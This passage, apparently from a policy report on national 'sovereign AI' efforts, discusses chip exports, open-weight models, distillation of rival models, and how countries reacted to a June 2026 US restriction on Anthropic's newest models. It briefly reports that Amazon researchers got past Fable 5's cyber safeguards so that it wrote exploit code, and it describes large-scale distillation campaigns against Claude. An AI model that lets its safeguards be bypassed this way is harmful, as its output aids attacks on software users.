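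Chips are a poor example of supply dampening the drive for frontier AI, because a country needs them to train its own models, whereas a rented model can replace one it would otherwise train. Access to H200s might make Chinese companies less interested in Huawei's chips, but there's no obvious reason it should make DeepSeek less interested in matching OpenAI. DeepSeek was among the companies seeking H200s for training. If the sales affected the drive for frontier models at all, they probably strengthened it slightly by making the attempt cheaper.

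China wanted its own chip industry long before the H20 existed, and neither the H20 sales nor the halts changed that aim. The April 2025 halt may have made officials warier of the H200, as Wang and Delach believe. But it is impossible to say whether Beijing would have welcomed the H200 if H20 sales had never been interrupted. Beijing had already been building up Huawei for years, and the H200 threatened Huawei's sales whether or not the supply was reliable.

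The United States also never tried either of the more clear-cut policies, selling China its best chips or refusing all sales for long enough to see what a complete denial would do. Even during the halts, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad, buy weaker ones or find smuggled ones.

Beijing's response to the November rule may reveal more about its priorities, because the rule makes renting harder. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia sent the 600,000 H200s there under licence, they may now need only Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Letting them in would help Chinese developers stay close to the frontier but hurt Huawei. If Beijing keeps them out while its developers lose access to data centres in Malaysia, it will be accepting slower progress on frontier models to protect its chipmakers.

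## Whether open models replace a national model or help to build one

No government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas Beijing can hold up Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong. If a secure supply of good-enough AI makes countries lose interest in building their own, the effect should therefore be easiest to see with open weights. But recipients can also train a downloaded model further, so it may become the starting point for a national model.

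### What a country can do with the weights

The cheapest option is to run an open model without any further training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which just about fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars and would have enough capacity for a ministry, but not for a country.

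A little extra training can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. *AI value chain*, an essay on the blog of the developer Shisa AI, describes how the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a Chinese open model on examples labelled by its experts. The trained model scored 84.7 per cent at analysing documents. The best frontier models scored below 80 per cent, even with prompts written by the same experts, and cost about 14 times as much to run.

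Teaching a model a new language takes far more text, and training one from scratch takes trillions of tokens. The table shows estimates of the computing power each requires, based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It also includes Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 for comparison. The two middle rows are illustrations.

| What the recipient does | Example | Operations | Share of GPT-5's training |
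|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Any download | None for training | 0 |
| Adapts it | 32 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1/86,000 |
| Trains it much further | 70 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1/520 |
| Trains its own from scratch | The Emirati model K2-V2: 70 billion parameters, 12.25 trillion tokens | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/13 |

Recipients can also copy the published methods without using the weights. This mostly saves them money on experiments, which account for most of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

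Training a decent model from scratch has become surprisingly cheap. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes Motif, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 staff and 768 Nvidia B200 chips. The computing power for its Motif 3 model, including experiments, cost about $15 million. In the summer of 2026, the model beat the best American open models on the Artificial Analysis index.

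That was still far short of a frontier-scale run. If all 768 chips had worked on a single model for a year, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a tenth of Grok 4's total of 5 × 10²⁶.

### Six countries with national models

The United Arab Emirates first built on a foreign model and then trained its own. In September 2025 MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Three months later it released K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch, and in January 2026 it released a new version of K2 Think based on K2-V2. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls this version "fully sovereign" and says the team reused the basic training recipe from the Qwen-based version. The team had therefore been able to try out its methods on Qwen first.

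The new model still drew partly on foreign work. The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) describes about 950 billion words of training text that the team generated with a small open model from Mistral, alongside more than 3.5 trillion from English web pages. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a method DeepSeek had published. Another Abu Dhabi institute had trained its Falcon models from scratch in 2023, so the Emirates didn't get the idea of building models from Qwen.

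India followed a similar path. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national model from scratch. A month later Sarvam released a model built on one of Mistral's, but it continued with the plan and in February 2026 released two models of its own, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

Singapore is the clearest case of open models replacing home-built ones. It trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, but has since built new versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore mainly wanted a model that handled South-East Asian languages well, and it had little reason to keep training from scratch once it could get most of that by adapting an existing model.

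Japan both adapts open models and builds its own. Researchers in Tokyo make the Swallow models by training Llama and other open models further on Japanese text, while the telecoms company NTT trained its tsuzumi 2 from scratch. Switzerland also trained Apertus, released in September 2025, from scratch, using 15 trillion tokens. Its universities wanted a model whose training data anyone could inspect, and most open-weight releases, however capable, don't include their training data.

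### South Korea's dispute over borrowed parts

South Korea has been the strictest about what counts as home-built. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to develop a national model, with a budget of about $350 million. KoreaTechDesk gives the target as at least 95 per cent of global performance, which is much closer to a frontier goal than any target Singapore or Switzerland set. Five teams began that August, and the government planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained.

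Teams had to start from random weights and document all of their training. Around the end of the year, the head of another start-up accused one of the five, Upstage, of adapting a model from Zhipu. He cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' parameters. According to The Asia Business Daily, he later apologised and admitted he hadn't checked his claim well enough.

Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company, acknowledged that its model used an encoder from Qwen 2.5, but said it could replace it with its own at any time. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into something the language model can process. Naver's score was good enough for the next round, but the government disqualified it in January 2026. Critics complained in The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* that the government had never clearly defined "from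 scratch".

Kan and colleagues report that the resulting rule lets a team copy a foreign model's architecture but requires it to train every component itself. So open models still help the Korean teams as blueprints. The rule makes sense if South Korea wants people who know how to train a model, because borrowing weights doesn't teach them that, but it is odd if the aim is to have the best possible Korean model soon. In August the contest also eliminated Motif, which had the highest benchmark scores but came last with both the expert reviewers and the test users.

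Of these six countries, only Singapore gave up training its own base model because of open weights. That count probably understates how often open models replace national ones, because a list of national models leaves out every government that downloaded Qwen and never announced a project. We can also learn little about the frontier from these cases, because K2-V2 took only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Grok 4, and Apertus not much more. Open models helped the Emirates and India reach the point of training their own, but at that scale the goal is the one Andrew Ng describes in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which is to make sure nobody else can control what a country does with AI.

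### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer that distils asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to predict the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error. The alternative is often to hire human experts to write examples. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that Zyphra distils too, because this is "vastly cheaper" and gives much of the same quality.

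Distilling a small model from a larger one can take far less computing than training it from scratch. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that a model with 8 billion parameters takes 1.2 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train from scratch and about 622 to distil. The second figure excludes the computing needed for the larger model. The distilled model also loses some of the larger model's ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97. On a harder science test it scored 62 per cent against R1's 72, and a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34.

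Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to distil them, although Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month, and it accused Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

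The numbers have since grown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that three American security agencies named those three companies, along with Alibaba and two others, in an advisory of 8 September. Anthropic separately attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry distils and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the whole industry distils, but evidence from Reuters makes the ministry's denial hard to believe. Its review of more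 than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

### How much distillation contributed

None of these counts measures how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it has an obvious interest in saying so and gives no estimate.

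Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation makes a gap like that several times smaller but doesn't close it. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI also suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

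The share of a new model's performance that comes from a stronger model's answers is probably falling as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use the stronger model's answers near the start of the later stages of training, to show their own model what good reasoning looks like. A long period of reinforcement learning follows. Beren agrees that the big gains come from reinforcement learning.

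Lambert also doubts that followers need the best model as a teacher. Researchers often find that a smaller one works better, and Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3's training. But MiniMax evidently thought a newer model was better. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within a day.

ByteDance offers a rough comparison, because it reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation altogether would set Chinese laboratories back temporarily. Independent ones such as Moonshot would suffer most, and the big technology companies less, because they have plenty of their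 own data. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, which may soon allow a test. If Moonshot and MiniMax fall further behind in 2027 and ByteDance doesn't, distillation mattered a lot.

### Coding agents

Besides copying a good model's answers, a rival can use the model to help build its own. Leicht says coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, already do much of the daily work in a frontier laboratory, while the staff come up with ideas. A new laboratory that can rent those agents can have them do much of its work from the first day.

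The supplier can slow any rival programme by refusing to rent it AI agents, and Leicht expects researchers to be much slower without them. His $500 billion plan includes $3 billion for foreign agents, but only for the first 18 months, because by then the project should have its own. He told 80,000 Hours that the project could start with Chinese open-weight agents instead, but that this would make it "even more of an uphill battle".

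Renting also does not bring the follower level with the leader, because the leading laboratories can use better agents internally than the ones they sell. Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader's private agents double the speed of its research, and the agents it sells make a follower's research 1.5 times as fast. Each year the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old speed and the follower makes one and a half. The follower still loses ground, but half as fast as it would without the agents. Leicht's claim rests on his judgement, but the reasoning applies to any country that depends on its competitor for research tools.

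The coding agent that a finance ministry rents to maintain its tax software is the same product that a national laboratory would use to build a rival model. A nuclear supplier, by contrast, could sell reactor fuel without also supplying enrichment engineers.

### If the open supply dries up

A government can keep the weights it has, but it has no right to the next release. Kan and colleagues imagine an organisation in 2028 that must keep its data on its own machines and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has published a better one.

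Most of the best open models are Chinese, so their availability depends heavily on Beijing. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. It would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not accessing them over the internet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

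The draft doesn't affect models that countries have already downloaded, and the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Lambert noted on an Interconnects podcast that Xi Jinping had also committed to open source as a strategy in a speech around the time Kimi K3 came out. But even a simplified licence could give Beijing a say in whether the next Kimi is released with open weights, and a country planning around Chinese models now has to consider that.

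Companies also change their minds about whether to release open models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, and it then indicated that it would "eventually" offer open versions. Epoch AI also saw Alibaba leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu had switched from closed to open after DeepSeek's success with R1. Some licences are becoming more restrictive. For example, any company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3.

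Nvidia has the strongest commercial reason to keep open models coming. If Anthropic and OpenAI end up running most of the world's AI, Nvidia will have very few customers for its chips, and they will be able to bargain hard. Open weights are therefore unlikely to disappear altogether, but Nvidia's interest doesn't guarantee that they will stay within a few months of the frontier, which is what a government relying on them needs.

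### Closing the gap or keeping pace

Epoch AI finds that open models' lag behind the frontier has so far stayed roughly constant, even though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

Distillation and copied methods help a follower reach a level that someone else has already reached. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to develop better methods of its own faster than the leader does. Epoch AI thinks the laboratories with the most computing power are more likely to do that, because they can run more experiments. A follower close behind would at least be in a good position if it did make a breakthrough.

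A constant lag can also hide a growing disadvantage. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag is the first kind. The second could be much longer if progress at the frontier speeds up or the leaders stop selling their best models.

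In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that developers will restrict access whether or not a government tells them to, because they can't recover the cost of their research if others distil each model within six months. Kan and colleagues think it plausible that Anthropic and OpenAI will eventually stop selling access to their most capable models over the internet. Followers would then have to do more of the work themselves, with weaker agents and fewer chips. Countries like Singapore could go on adapting whatever is available. South Korea would find it harder to reach its 95 per cent target, and harder to measure its progress because it couldn't test the best models.

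## How allies and middle powers responded to the June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026, countries that import American AI lost the newest models for a few weeks but kept the older ones. On 12 June, the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The public got one of them back 19 days later. This episode is the closest there has been to a direct test of whether governments that can still buy second-best AI will try to build the best themselves.

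### The order and its reversal

Access to Anthropic's strongest models was already unequal before the order. In April, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. The list includes Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and India, but not Britain or any Gulf state. It is incomplete, so their absence proves little. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU had spent weeks negotiating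 for access, which Anthropic offered in early June.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Customers kept access to all its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

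The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every weaker model the company then tested could write the same code, including China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale. But if the result is right, foreigners could still get the skill that had alarmed Washington from a Chinese model.

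The government reversed the order in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Over 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

OpenAI's newest models were similarly delayed. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects that such a process keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after the Commerce Department approved it (Politis, *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*). So for five days at the end of June, the public could use neither company's latest model.

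In return for the US lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. None of these conditions gave foreign customers any assurance.

The legal basis for the order is also worrying for importers. The law firm Mayer Brown's client note, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. If the new reasoning survives in court, Washington could restrict foreign access to any American model in the same way. An Anthropic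 customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

The EU waited much longer for the model than the general public did. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had the model, about three months after Anthropic first offered it.

### What the episode can test

The cut-off disrupted very little that people relied on. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for a ministry to reorganise its work around it. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. If he meant Fable 5, the pilots were at most three days old. Everyone could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until 9 June.

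In the earlier calculation, the order changed p, the recipients' estimate of the chance of a cut-off. It barely changed the value of the AI that countries had, and it did little direct damage. The episode is therefore evidence of what happens when a supplier loses some of its customers' trust while sub-frontier supply continues. It is much weaker evidence of how a country would behave after several years with only second-best models.

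There is also no comparison group, because the order applied to every foreigner. Researchers can at best compare a government's plans before and after the order, but AI budgets were already rising almost everywhere.

American customers also reacted, which suggests that some of the alarm was unrelated to sovereignty. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* cites Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, as saying that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. These companies wanted a second supplier, which does not indicate a wish to build a frontier model.

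### Europe

The EU announced its largest sum on 3 June, nine days before the order, when the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. The package includes one proposed law on chips and another on cloud computing and AI. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets of €200 billion for data centres over the next decade, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres), and €2 billion for open-source software. These add up to €422 billion, but most of it is money the Commission hopes to attract. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not settled how to finance it. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. Cristina Caffarra, who wants Europe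 to build its own technology, called the package "very feeble".

The package is mainly about chips and data centres. It would triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but those data centres could run Claude as easily as a model from Mistral.

After 12 June, politicians talked much more about models. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own language models and open weights or would "face digital colonization". His German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) said Europe was not developing frontier models at the necessary scale and called for an immediate summit.

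Many of the strongest statements came from people who didn't control a budget. In France they included Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, and Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, who both warned that a country that depended on others could be unplugged. Opposition politicians and candidates have good reason to give such warnings and don't have to find the money to act on them.

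Serving European leaders wanted both independence and better access. Euronews reported on 17 June that France and Germany had called for European AI sovereignty at a Paris technology fair (*France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). On the same day, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a G7 meeting attended by Dario Amodei that Europe and America had to be "strong partners in AI". She wanted Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to Newswav's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’*. On 30 June, Abdullahi reported a proposal to bring Anthropic to Europe instead of replacing it (*Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026).

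France also announced that it would replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with a French supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the Anthropic case, which makes this the clearest example of a government attributing a decision to the order. But Palantir's software isn't a frontier model, and France had been moving away from American software for some time.

Nearly six months after the order, Europe announced something closer to a frontier programme. On 2 December, seven countries, including France, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory, with the Commission's support. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens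 lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years and that governments will contribute computing time.

EFAI's computing power is large for a public laboratory. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news story, puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year, the output of about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips are as fast as Nvidia's H100 and reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. At that rate, the laboratory could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about two weeks and GPT-5's in under six months, but Grok 4's would take three and a half years.

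However, the laboratory will start nearly two years after Grok 4 came out. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since then, the largest in mid-2027 will use around 8 × 10²⁷ operations. A run a tenth of that size, the smallest that would count as frontier-scale, would take all of EFAI's computing power for more than five years. Chips twice as fast would halve the time, but the laboratory also needs computing power for experiments.

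EFAI's organisers seem to have allowed for this. Le Fil IA says the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so the organisers may be hoping to find a method that the American companies have missed. That is a sensible use of limited computing power and counts as wanting to reach the frontier, but success would depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can plan.

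Most of the initial money is also private, and Europe has a poor record of raising private investment. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, argues that Brussels tends to meet its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it relies on private investors. His subject was a planned €50 billion technology fund, but the same worry applies to EFAI's €800 million.

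### Canada, Britain, Asia and the Gulf

The table places each recipient on the four-step yardstick: official statements (1), money committed (2), computing power acquired (3) and a training run at frontier scale (4). A country with national models counts as having reached step 3, even if a company or university trained them.

| Recipient | In place before 12 June 2026 | Step | Added by early December 2026 | Step |
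|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Technological Sovereignty Package, 3 June: €422 billion target | 2 | EFAI, 2 December: over €1 billion and 100 million GPU-hours a year | 2 |
| France | 1,456 H100 chips in the Jean Zay supercomputer, support for Mistral | 3 | Replacement of Palantir, June; a share in EFAI, December | 2 |
| Canada | About $1.5 billion for computing, announced by late 2024 | 2 | Call to "build out and diversify", June | 1 |
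| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI supercomputer, 2025: 5,448 Nvidia chips | 3 | Ministerial statement on AI and defence, June | 1 |
| Japan | The tsuzumi 2 and Swallow models | 3 | No new sum known | Unclear |
| South Korea | National model contest, June 2025: about $350 million | 3 | Same contest, next elimination round in August | Unchanged |
| India | Plan for 10,000 chips; Sarvam's own models, February 2026 | 3 | French proposal for joint work, June; no sum known | Unclear |
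| United Arab Emirates | K2-V2, December 2025; access deal with the United States | 3 | No new sum known | Unclear |

Nobody had reached step 4 before the order, and nobody has announced a run of that size since. But outside Europe and South Korea, the evidence for the months since June is mostly speeches from the first few days, when no government could have passed a new budget. A government listed as "No new sum known" may therefore still have spent money.

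Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it simply accepted the situation and didn't "build out and diversify". A country could diversify by buying from Mistral as well as Anthropic, so his remark is weak evidence that Canada wants its own frontier model. Canada's funding for computing predates the cut-off by at least 18 months, so the cut-off did not prompt it.

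British politicians drew different lessons from the cut-off. Carns wanted Britain to develop its own cutting-edge AI. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British regulation for putting safety ahead of building AI. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the best models now decided who won wars. Security motives of this kind have often preceded nuclear programmes, but his statement didn't commit the government to building a British model. In July, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) was still urging the government to sort out funding for start-ups.

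South Korea set its target of 95 per cent of global performance a year before the order, so the order can't explain the target. The government held the August round of its contest roughly on schedule and eliminated Motif, a strong team that a government alarmed by the order might have kept. This suggests the order had little effect on the contest, though South Korea may have responded in other ways.

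The Financial Times' list of Mythos users included Japanese, Indian and South Korean organisations. All three countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure chip supplies and keep members close to American technology. India had joined only in February. Two days after the order, Emmanuel Macron spoke in Nice about a joint French and Indian approach to "reliable, open and safe AI", but Indian companies still have strong ties to American developers. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees.

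The Emirates had the most to fear from the precedent, because the order made no exception for countries with access deals like theirs. They did already have K2 Think V2, which would have kept working. It is far too small to replace Fable 5, but it could do some of the routine work.

### How much of this the order caused

European governments had been trying to depend less on American technology well before the June cut-off. Nolan mentions the tariffs of President Trump's second term and his demand that Denmark give up Greenland. The European Parliament had already replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* traces the June package to a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

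The limited release of Mythos Preview was a separate grievance. From April, a group of mainly private organisations could look for flaws in their software with a model that European authorities didn't have. Anthropic had chosen to restrict the model before the American government issued any order. The EU would quite possibly have wanted more control over AI even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

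The EU set its €422 billion target before the order, while EFAI's roughly €1 billion came after it. The two sums aren't really comparable, since the first is an investment target for a whole industry and the second pays for a laboratory. But counting the whole European effort as a response to the cut-off would greatly overstate the effect.

EFAI is harder to explain by dates alone. Seven governments and their private partners probably needed more than a few months to agree on a laboratory, so they had probably started before June. Telecompaper describes the laboratory's purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers, and an American order doesn't explain the wish to rely less on China. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), presents the laboratory as a way to advance European research in "sovereign AI", a phrase French officials were using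 long before Fable 5. The order most likely made an existing idea more urgent or easier to fund.

In Europe the reaction continued after 1 July, which suggests that the order caused more than a brief panic. On 7 July Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reported a new plan from the Commission. EFAI followed five months after the public regained access to Fable 5, and the next day Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported an alliance of companies that hoped to "win the AI race".

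Supply didn't fully return to normal on 1 July, though. The EU was still waiting for Anthropic's most powerful model, OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6, and Lutnick could restore the controls whenever he thought circumstances had changed. European governments may have continued their efforts because they expected another cut-off, rather than because they were still angry about the last one. This matters because a supplier could influence their expectations.

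### How the programmes compare with the frontier

Before the order, Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single funding round, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*. That is more than 50 times a budget of €1 billion and nearly 190 times the South Korean contest's budget. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, while Leicht estimated that an independent frontier programme would cost about $125 billion a year.

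Only the Technological Sovereignty Package is large enough to compare with American companies' investment. Spread over ten years, it comes to about $49 billion a year, or 7 per cent of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. That figure overstates Europe's investment in AI, because the package also covers ordinary cloud services and chips for cars and factories, and the money may not arrive.

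Most of the programmes don't aim at the frontier. Of the eight recipients in the table, only the EU and South Korea have a programme that aims at or near it, and only the EU's came after the order. France, Japan, India and the Emirates have national models or developers that would serve mainly as a fallback, or that handle local languages better. Canada and Britain have paid for computing power that researchers and companies could use for many things, including running foreign models.

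None of the eight has made leverage over the supply chain its main aim. The closest is the package's €120 billion for semiconductors, since a stronger chip industry might give Europe bargaining power. Faster adoption is a larger part of the European effort than the speeches suggest, because the new data centres will mostly be useful for running models.

The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) found a similar pattern more widely. Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have funded their own computing power to support it. Most countries with a strategy take sovereignty to mean managing the risks of dependence.

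The loss of trust in June led one group of countries to fund frontier research on a small scale and many politicians to demand more. This partly supports the view that unreliable supply strengthens the drive for frontier capability. It fits at least as well with the view that cost holds countries back, since even openly alarmed governments committed too little to build a frontier model. The effect on political speeches was strong, but it did not extend to frontier-scale training runs.

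### Secure the access, or build something smaller

Not everyone thought the order was a reason to build a national frontier model. *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026), published in the Korea Times, argued that national champions solve the wrong problem. Ren Ito chairs Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, so he might have been expected to ask for public money to train a Japanese frontier model. He thinks even a country willing to spend tens of billions would face daunting odds, because a breakthrough becomes ordinary within months. He recommends that countries instead preserve their access to American models and learn to switch easily between several suppliers, which would make a threat to withdraw one model much less effective.

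Ito also wants governments to be able to test models themselves, through AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies. Britain has an advantage here because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The order still applied to British users, but a government that can compare Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 can measure how much capability it has lost.

The weak point in Ito's plan is that one government can restrict several suppliers at once. A customer who had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI after 12 June would have found two weeks later that GPT-5.6 was also restricted. A mix of suppliers protects a country from US restrictions only if at least one isn't American, and the best non-American suppliers are Chinese.

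By contrast, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity and can run in smaller data centres. If the gap to the best American models is only a few percentage points, she doubts that closing it is worth a race. In her view, talk of being left behind helps the companies that sell the technology.

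Wachter's argument is strong for a hospital or a tax office but much less convincing for the most difficult cyber work. In Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon technique, several weaker models matched Fable 5 on a task that had frightened the American government. But Anthropic also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and models a few points apart on a general benchmark can differ greatly in this skill.

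Australia has gone furthest in trying to secure the supply. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, went to San Francisco around the beginning of September and said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia. He offered political stability, infrastructure and Australia's membership of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The order was evidently still fresh in memory two months after Fable 5 came back, but Australia responded by seeking a closer relationship with the supplier.

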